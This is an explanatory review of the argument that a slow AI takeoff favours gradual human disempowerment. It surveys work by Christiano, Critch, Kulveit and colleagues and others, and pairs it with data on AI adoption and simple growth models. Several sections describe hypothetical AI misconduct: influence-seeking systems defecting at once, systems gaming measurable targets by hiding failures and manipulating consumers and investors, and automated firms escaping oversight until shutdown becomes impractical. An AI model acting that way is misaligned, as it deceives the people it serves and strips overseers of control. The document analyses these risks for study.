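# Slow AI takeoff and the risk of gradual disempowerment

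## The claim and the terms it uses

Gradual disempowerment is a cumulative and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture. It would happen as artificial intelligence (AI) systems took over the work and decisions through which people now exert that influence, without anyone having to seize power. Researchers on AI risk contrast it with a sudden takeover, in which one or more AI systems seize control in a short and decisive episode. For a long time, the standard picture was a sudden takeover by a system that had goals its developers did not intend and became strong enough to overpower everyone.

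Some writers think the speed of AI progress determines whether sudden takeover or gradual disempowerment is the greater risk. They argue that slow progress makes gradual disempowerment the main risk, because AI would have time to spread through firms, governments and households before any system could overpower humanity. Competition would then push firms to delegate decisions to AI, since those that did would outpace those that used it as a tool and left decisions to managers. As delegation spread, institutions could run without people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and would lose much of their reason to serve people. No single decision would mark the loss, so there would be no obvious moment to resist it.

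These are separate claims, and it is quite possible to accept some of them and reject others.

### Takeoff, takeover and disempowerment

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to abilities far beyond human ones. A slow takeoff lasts years or longer, and AI is widely used before any system could overpower humanity. A fast takeoff lasts between a few days and about a year, which leaves little time for AI to spread before a system could overpower humanity.

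The word "slow" is a little misleading. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field, points out in his long commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" and "slow" are relative to the standard scenario, and that a slow takeoff could take as little as a handful of years. He reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that disempowerment as a whole might take five to ten years, and adds that the point of no return could come sooner. The point of no return is also distinct from the final harm. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who writes as Davidad and who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away, but human extinction ten to twenty years away, because robotics is hard. These figures are guesses by informed people and were not derived from data.

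*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that definition, a humanity that survives but permanently loses the ability to steer anything may have suffered an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the starting point for most later discussion, distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich. The paper's example of the relative kind is many Indigenous cultures in North America, which by some measures are more productive than ever but have little influence in the states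 around them. It counts relative disempowerment as an enormous loss too. A reader who disagrees will find the whole argument less alarming, because the step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the more speculative part of it.

### Capability, adoption and the number of actors

Discussions of takeoff speed often treat three things as one: how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast organisations adopt AI, and how many actors have it. The chain above depends on all three, and each can change independently.

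AI capability and adoption can advance at different rates. A laboratory could build a system far beyond human ability within a month and not release it to customers. Capabilities could also stall for a decade while firms caught up on uses for the systems they already had. Slow progress gives AI time to spread but does not ensure that it will. Licensing laws, cost, habit and distrust could keep people in their jobs throughout a slow takeoff, and institutions would then continue to depend on people.

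The number of actors matters because the second link in the chain is competition, which is strongest in a multipolar world, one with several powerful actors or AI systems, none of them dominant. Slow takeoff makes such a world more plausible, since rivals have time to catch up with a leader, but it does not guarantee one. A government with a monopoly on advanced AI would face less pressure to hand over decisions, but it would still face some. Kulveit and colleagues list reasons for a state to automate even without rivals: AI administrators work around the clock and, if the state can control them, do not build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

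### How the idea developed

The idea of a slow catastrophe predates current AI. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories. "Bangs" are relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction. "Crunches" permanently block humanity's development, although human life continues. In a "shriek", an advanced successor civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", the slow category, a "posthuman" civilisation arises and then evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or nearly so. In one of his two main examples of a whimper, evolutionary development erodes human potential and core values. He thought this process might take a long time and might be impossible to stop once it began, so preventing it from starting might be the only workable defence.

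That last thought appears almost unchanged in the current literature, but the scenario does not. Under this heading, Bostrom was worried about a posthuman civilisation losing what makes it valuable, not about humans losing control to machines. People who stay alive but permanently lose the power to shape their future would arguably fit his "crunch" better than his "whimper".

Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a mechanism through an imagined company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with an optimisation algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. Each replacement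 raises profits and removes a human purpose from the firm. Eventually an algorithm-run fund owns the company, and its customers are trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. Economic growth continues but is no longer connected to anything a person wants.

Alexander raised a good objection to his own story. The first companies exist to sell to humans, the next ones to sell to those companies, and so on, so all demand should ultimately trace back to humans. A closed loop, such as a steel company and a mining-robot company that trade only with each other, could form only by accident, or because a hundred layers of suppliers each served the layer below slightly wrongly. The objection is stronger against an economy with no human purpose at all than against one that people nominally own but cannot direct. Alexander also did not expect the scenario to happen. It assumed strong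 AI, fast economic growth and no fast takeoff, meaning no near-term "intelligence explosion" (a runaway burst of improvement). He thought it more likely that such an explosion would produce superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, while the technology was still in the laboratory.

Three years later Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the gradual story was the more realistic one. He described two failures. In the one he called "going out with a whimper", society comes to run on powerful optimisation of whatever is easy to measure, and human reasoning loses its influence over events. In the "bang", influence-seeking AI systems that have become useful throughout the economy stop behaving well, causing a correlated automation failure in which many automated systems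 fail or defect at about the same time. The link in the chain about the missing moment of decision draws heavily on this post. Christiano expected that there might be no discrete point at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers would disagree in good faith about whether AI-run institutions were worse than ordinary lobbying or corporate short-sightedness. He offered this as a story, and conceded that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true in detail.

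In 2021 another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, shifted the emphasis from AI systems to the process around them. He coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a social process, such as market competition, that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. If the danger lies in such a process, fixing or removing one badly behaved AI system achieves little, because another takes its place. Critch later estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas) in a way that ends in extinction, with 80% of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues quote this estimate, which Critch presented as his belief. It shows how seriously one informed person takes the scenario, but it is not independent evidence for it.

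The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave the two sides of this contrast their academic names in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Her decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from superintelligent AI lies in sudden, very large events that either wipe humanity out or damage its prospects beyond recovery. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She draws both as curves of severity against time. The decisive curve rises sharply around the arrival of superintelligence, while the accumulative curve zigzags up towards the same critical threshold, with partial recoveries. The curves are schematic, and she leaves how to set a value for the threshold to other work, so nobody can yet use them to tell how close a society is to it.

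Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is related to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis but requires no shock or collapse. In Kasirzadeh's account, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment make a society brittle, and a modest shock then causes it to collapse. Under gradual disempowerment, the economy and the state may work very well by the usual measures throughout. A government that watches for growing fragility would therefore be looking for the wrong thing if the institutions slipping from human control were also becoming more efficient.

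### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues in outline

The paper dates from January 2025, and a version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The authors use "alignment" of whole societies as well as of machines, and mean by it the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. They are careful to add that an aligned system in this sense need not be just. Their case rests on six claims:

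1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments are at present fairly well aligned with human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People act on them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labour and thought, which gives them a built-in reason to serve people (implicit alignment).
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift from what people want.
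4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in others, as when a company turns economic power into favourable regulation.
6. If misalignment grows across the systems together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

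The first two claims describe the present, and historians and economists can check them. Claims 3 to 5 are conditional and hedged, and they are hard to dispute in their weak form, which is only that influence *may* drift. The argument depends most on claim 6, where "may" becomes "likely", and on the "if" in claim 3, since someone has to show that firms and states really would dispense with people. The paper's reason for thinking they would is competitive pressure. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the paper but thinks its case could be stronger, would add a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act without any real control by their owners, because owners who insist on control lose to those who do not. He is right that the argument relies on this. Without it, one could accept all six claims and still picture a different grim outcome, in which the owners of AI hold power and everybody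 else has lost it.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička gives a more hostile reading in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues as writers of "gradual scenarios" and objects that all their feedback loops reinforce the danger. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, he writes, although conflict and collective action have redirected technologies before. The objection is fair to both accounts in general, but less fair to Kulveit and colleagues on one point, because they do briefly address opposition. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway both policy and public opinion.

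### What it means for slow takeoff to "favour" gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress is enough for catastrophe, not that a slow takeoff is worse than a fast one. They want readers who have prepared only for an abrupt takeover to see that disaster could also come gradually. Mowshowitz makes a conditional claim, that gradual disempowerment is the baseline outcome in worlds that have already escaped the more dramatic dangers, including worlds where developers have succeeded in making AI do what its users want.

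The further claim that slow takeoff *favours* gradual disempowerment can mean either that gradual disempowerment is a larger share of the total risk when takeoff is slow, or that the risk of gradual disempowerment is itself larger. If a slow takeoff made sudden takeover much less likely and changed nothing else, gradual disempowerment would become a larger share of the total risk even though its own risk had not grown.

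Christiano's post makes both points. On share, he expected the broad deployment of AI that his story relies on to become less likely as takeoff gets faster, with the same basic problems then arising inside a single laboratory. On amount, he held that the problems are worse where progress is relatively fast, and that he would be scared even with several years to prepare. Some of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe also get worse with speed. They worry that AI will develop faster than regulators can respond, and that accelerating cultural change will leave people too little time to build up resistance to new forms of manipulation.

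## How takeoff speed affects how widely AI spreads

Whether a slow takeoff leads to widespread AI depends on the time until some AI system could overpower humanity and the time AI takes to spread through firms, governments and households. The ratio between these two periods determines how much people will have handed over to AI by the time a system could overpower them. A five-year takeoff is long if firms adopt AI in three years and short if they need thirty.

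### The two clocks in numbers

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again among the last holdouts. On the simplest such curve, the logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the share of firms that have adopted the technology divided by the share that have not) grow by the same factor every year.

In a hypothetical case where adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, the odds of adoption rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, or about 1.55-fold a year. If adoption is now 20%, the odds are 0.25. After one year they reach 0.39, or 28% adoption. Adoption reaches 48% after three years and 95% after ten.

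More generally, let T be the number of years until some AI could overpower humanity, and D the number of years adoption needs to go from 10% to 90%. Starting from 20%, the odds of adoption when the first clock runs out are

0.25 × 81^(T/D)

Only the ratio T/D appears in the formula. The table gives the resulting adoption for a few values.

| T | D = 5 years | D = 10 years | D = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
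| 1 year | 38% | 28% | 22% |
| 3 years | 78% | 48% | 28% |
| 10 years | over 99% | 95% | 52% |

A three-year takeoff with thirty-year diffusion ends with the same 28% adoption as a one-year takeoff with ten-year diffusion, so a longer takeoff doesn't necessarily leave AI more widespread. Real adoption may level off well below 100%, and the speeds of takeoff and diffusion may affect each other, which the formula doesn't account for.

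### Using AI is different from delegating to it

Gradual disempowerment requires people to delegate to AI, and the share of firms that use AI is a poor measure of delegation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, cite an American Medical Association survey that found most doctors use AI. But that figure includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These doctors still make the diagnosis and remain liable for it.

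Delegation could follow the same kind of curve as use, starting much lower. If AI now made 2% of the decisions that matter, and delegation took ten years to go from 10% to 90%, AI would make 3% of them after one year, 7% after three and 62% after ten. On these invented numbers, AI would become a common tool during a three-year takeoff but make few of these decisions, whereas it would make most of them by the end of a ten-year takeoff. The 2% is a guess because surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, and much less often which decisions it has handed to AI.

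### How fast capabilities are growing

No one can directly measure how close an AI system is to being able to overpower humanity. The best available measures track general ability, and people have to guess at what level the danger would begin.

Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the best score in March 2023 at about 126, for OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that scores grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it scored OpenAI's newest flagship model at 167. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch estimates for the period since 2024. Growth has been fast, but the index shows no sign of a runaway burst.

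METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates from the January data that the horizon doubles roughly every three and a half months, or grows about tenfold a year, compared with METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months. According to the post, the speed-up could be an artefact, and the March correction lowered the newest points, so the true pace is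 probably a little slower.

The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current set of tasks, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but within months it could no longer measure the best model's time horizon with any precision. The measure can therefore no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

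METR also says explicitly that an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored much lower when people judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm graded it. Most jobs are messy in this way, so time horizons can grow very quickly while the amount of work firms can safely hand to AI grows much more slowly.

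### How fast firms are adopting AI

US data on AI adoption looked flat for much of 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* (January 2026) used the Census Bureau's survey of firms to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. In a separate tracker by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, the share of working-age adults using generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later.

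*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI, measured with a newer wording of the Census question, rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. A logistic curve through those two points takes between eleven and twelve years to go from 10% to 90%, which is close to the invented example. The fit is very rough, because rounding in the two percentages alone would allow anything from about nine to sixteen years, and two points cannot show that the curve is logistic.

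Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese news report. The US Chamber of Commerce found that 66% of small US firms use AI, up from 23% in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The surveys differ in whom they ask and what they count as use, so combining their figures into one trend can show growth that did not happen.

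The surveys agree more closely on how deeply firms use AI. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all. More than 90% of the firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its programme for small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Alumni of a business programme are not typical owners, so both numbers probably overstate AI adoption among small firms in general.

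Among the firms in that survey that use AI, the share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. AI is therefore moving closer to important decisions in these firms, but about 74% of the owners who use it had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

Usage records are more exact than surveys. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. The product's text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that had already adopted it by June 2025, output grew about fourfold, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers using it more, which a survey that counts adopters would miss. But the output came overwhelmingly from ordinary chat and similar tools, with little from agents, which are AI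 systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Early-career workers also sent many more messages than senior ones, which suggests heavier use among people who make fewer of a firm's decisions. OpenAI employs or paid all five authors, and the data cover only its own customers.

McKinsey's figures on agents come closest to measuring delegation. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. On a logistic curve, that pace would take agents from 10% to 90% of large firms in about seven and a half years. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey would also count a firm scaling agents that draft replies for a person to approve the same way as a firm scaling agents that set prices unsupervised.

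*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm choosing when to make an expensive and irreversible commitment to an AI system. When the technology improves quickly, AI becomes more valuable, but a system built around today's model may soon be obsolete, so the firm may do best to run small trials and wait. Adoption figures can therefore overstate or understate a firm's progress, because a firm with many scattered trials might be failing to commit or might be building skills that it will use later. Rapid progress can delay commitment, but a firm that commits late will commit to a much stronger system and may hand over more to it at once.

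### The case that diffusion is slow whatever the capabilities

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, argues that AI will spread slowly however quickly the underlying methods improve. It separates the invention of new methods, such as large language models, from the development of products, their adoption by people and firms, and wider diffusion, which may require new laws, norms and ways of organising work. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a breakthrough in methods doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades, even if developers could speed up progress in methods without limit. This means that the performance of new models neither supports nor refutes their view.

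Much of their evidence concerns decisions where errors have serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as criminal risk and insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution is sensible. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

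Outside dangerous settings, *AI as Normal Technology* attributes slow adoption to the time it takes to reorganise work. Electric dynamos brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. More recently, in 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's lecture slides, which have the same title as the essay, note that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that this does not seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any identified skill.

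The opposing evidence is mostly about how many people use AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that 40% of US employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons ignore intensity of use. One study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A personal computer also cost far more to buy than a chatbot costs to try. They are right on this point, though the growth among ChatGPT Enterprise customers suggests that intensity is now rising fast as well.

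A stronger reply is that advanced AI might do the work of adaptation itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the position that future systems could adjust to an organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. By contrast, people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Software development gives this view some support, since coding assistants became common among developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same report lists obstacles that more capable AI would not remove so easily, including regulation, cultural resistance, and the cost of integration for the small and medium-sized firms that employ 60% of the world's workers. Regulators and insurers can keep a person in charge of decisions long after AI could make better ones.

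If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how fast AI spreads, a takeoff of a few years is too short for gradual disempowerment. If diffusion takes thirty years and takeoff takes three, use reaches only 28% in the table above, and delegation would be lower still. The first link in the chain would then hold only for takeoffs that last decades.

But they do not expect the first deadline to arrive within any period they can foresee. They reject fast takeoff, and they think superintelligence is incoherent as usually described. Without that deadline, slow diffusion only postpones the problem. A society that delegates its decisions over forty years ends up in the same place as one that does so over ten, unless it uses the extra time to change course. The forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

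Narayanan and Kapoor's case against gradual disempowerment has to rest on people keeping control of AI. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and that firms will avoid poorly controlled AI because its errors make it a bad investment. They consider inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding very serious but unlikely to be existential. They concede that if a person must approve every AI decision, that person usually ends up as a rubber stamp, or the firm loses to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues would agree. Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in lighter forms of oversight, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although rivalry between armies could create some of the strongest pressure to delegate decisions to AI.

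### Fast progress inside the laboratories, slow adoption outside

When AI capabilities grow fast but adoption is slow, a gap opens between AI companies and everyone else, and some of it is already visible. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and it used its own models to make the second estimate. Still, they describe much heavier use of AI than in the US economy as a whole, where 22% of firms report using it at all.

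How far AI capabilities can get ahead of adoption depends on whether developers can build very advanced AI without putting it to work in the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, asks whether this can happen in an "ivory tower". Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is largely no. The game-playing system AlphaZero could improve in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed two decades, because each improvement required more driving on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. If most valuable skills resemble driving, slow adoption would slow capabilities too. AI research looks more like AlphaZero's situation, since a laboratory can write code, run experiments and check many of the results without any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive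 self-improvement, meaning that AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks that much of the disagreement about the danger is about how quickly human-level AI would transform the real world. She suspects that many people who are not especially worried expect human-level AI soon but expect that transformation to take a very long time. She suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots, would happen in one calendar year, counted at the old human pace. On the fast view, AI research speeds up enormously within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chipmaking,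 so people outside the AI companies would see the change coming.

In the mixed case, people outside the labs could experience a fast takeoff even after years of steady progress on benchmarks. When a system first became able to overpower humanity, employers would still need workers and governments would still need taxpayers, so the implicit alignment of those institutions would be largely intact. Only a few companies would have delegated deeply to AI, and Christiano expected the same basic problems to arise inside them in a fast takeoff. If no system or owner used its new power to seize control, AI would keep spreading, but with far stronger systems, and firms that had been waiting for the technology to settle could delegate much more in a single step.

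## How competition and measurable targets displace human judgement

Competition could push organisations from using AI to letting it make decisions, because those that wait for a person to decide fall behind. Measurable targets could have the same effect, because AI may become far better at hitting a target than people are at judging whether the target is worth hitting. Critch argues the first point through a story he calls the Production Web, and Christiano argues the second in the first half of *What failure looks like*.

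### The Production Web

Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with a research advance that lets software combine language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use the advance to build "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle some conflicts between colleagues. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those that don't automate their decisions begin to fall behind.

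More automated companies negotiate faster and can handle more deals, so they increasingly trade with each other, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities. With the help of robotic manufacturers, they form a network that can run without input from outside companies. One company in the network develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of the companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

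Human oversight fails in several places at once. Banks run by people are too slow for the web's companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Courts can do little, because US competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting very cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' goals threaten them, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Industry eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

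The early steps in Critch's scenario are easier to believe than the later ones. Many firms would buy software that made better decisions, but Critch gives no argument for his claim that a group of fast-trading companies would become self-sufficient. Alexander's objection that demand ultimately comes from people applies to that step. Critics also dispute whether companies would drift so far if their AI did what its owners wanted.

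### Why stopping one firm does not stop the process

Critch tells the story in three versions. In version 1a, above, AI automates management first. In version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant that automates the engineers, and one of the companies later extends it to management. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose significance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

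All three versions end the same way because each involves competitive pressure to produce, which is Critch's main example of a robust agent-agnostic process. He explains the idea with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from that restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

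Competition similarly corrects itself when one company is removed. Suppose a government closed the most automated construction company in the web. Its customers would still want cheap buildings, so the next most automated company would take the orders, and companies would still be rewarded for automating. Critch concludes that making individual AI systems or companies safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that someone also has to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable in any given industry. He thinks his argument holds at any speed of takeoff, and he also describes fast versions of the scenario.

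The three versions don't show that the process is robust, because Critch chose how each one ends. They vary the order of automation and the response of the banks, but in all of them automation gives companies a lasting advantage and no group of countries imposes the same limits on all competitors. If either assumption were false, the outcome could be different. The concept is most useful for deciding where to intervene, because a rule that binds every competitor affects the process, while a rule that binds one company mostly affects that company.

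### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's mechanism can work without any competitors. He argues that trial and error can reach some goals but not others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method is no use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would improve society, because the answer arrives years later, if at all. Helping him requires an understanding of what is going on. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the existing advantage of goals that are easy to measure.

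Christiano uses law enforcement as an example. A city wants less crime, but it can only count reported crime and complaints. At first the two fall together, since preventing crimes also reduces reports. But a system that searches through a huge number of strategies will also find ways to lower the count without making anyone safer. It might suppress complaints, hide the force's failures or create a false sense of security. Officials will notice some of this and improve the measure, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so officials find them by trial and error, which requires another measurable goal with the same weakness.

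He expects the same pattern elsewhere. Companies would pursue profit as a measure of value to consumers, and end up manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Lawmakers would pass bills optimised to look helpful, with increasingly convincing accounts of why things were going well. Ownership is easier to measure than actual control over what a company does, so investors would own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world.

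Competition makes this harder to escape. Christiano expects that some states may seriously slow their adoption of AI, and that they will then fall behind economically and militarily. The rest of the world would also be optimising for the appearance of prosperity, so these states would look worse by that measure.

Institutions pursued poor metrics long before AI, so the argument depends on AI improving trial and error more than it improves understanding. That assumption was more natural in 2019 than it is now. A language model can read every complaint a police force receives instead of counting them, which ought to make the real aim easier to track. But its developers trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and ratings are also easy to measure. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

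### Four pressures to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures that would push firms to adopt AI and give it authority. One is competitive pressure, which they describe much as Critch does and expect to affect decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation.

AI systems are also easier to scale than human experts, who each take years to train. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run the copies day and night, and retrain them all at once. This gives investors a reason to prefer firms that can grow by buying computers over firms that must recruit people.

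The third pressure comes from gaps in regulation. Employers face minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax when they hire people, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI systems had few equivalent burdens. This slightly overstates the difference, because a firm can be liable for a harmful decision whether a person or a program made it. Governments could relieve this pressure more easily than the others, since they wrote the labour rules and could tax or license AI.

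The last is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training staff for a task and students stop learning it because they expect AI to take it over. The skill becomes scarce, and the firms then need AI. Even an inaccurate forecast could set this off. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they might now be short of them and relying on software that was not ready to replace them.

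### How large the growth gap has to be

Competition can change an economy even if no manager ever changes his mind, because the firms that grow faster come to make up most of it. Suppose that half of an economy's output comes from firms that keep a person checking important decisions, and half from firms that don't. The two groups are otherwise identical, no firm switches, and the firms with human checks grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly. If growth compounds continuously, their share of output after t years is

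1 / (1 + e^(g × t))

where g is the growth gap as a fraction, here 0.05. Their share falls to 27% after 20 years and 12% after 40. With a gap of 50 points, it reaches 27% in two years.

| Growth gap | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48% | 44% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 points | 40% | 27% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 50 points | 27% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

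The effect of selection depends on the growth gap multiplied by time, so it requires a gap but not a slow takeoff. Over a five-year takeoff, a gap of 5 percentage points a year would reduce the slower-growing group's share only from 50% to 44%. A slower takeoff gives selection more time, but if the gap is small, even a decade or two may not be enough.

Lower output is also different from slower growth. If human checks permanently lowered a firm's output by 5% but did not affect its growth, the checking firms' share of output would fall from 50% to 49% and stay there. If their rivals instead doubled their output once, the share would fall to 33% and stay there. It would keep falling only if the unchecked firms kept improving faster or reinvested their extra profits to grow. The scalability of AI is the best reason to expect that they could.

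Owners can grow richer while their share of total wealth falls. If the checking firms grew by 2% a year and the others by 7%, the checking firms would still be about 50% larger after 20 years. Their owners would lose power relative to the owners of the other firms without ever becoming poorer.

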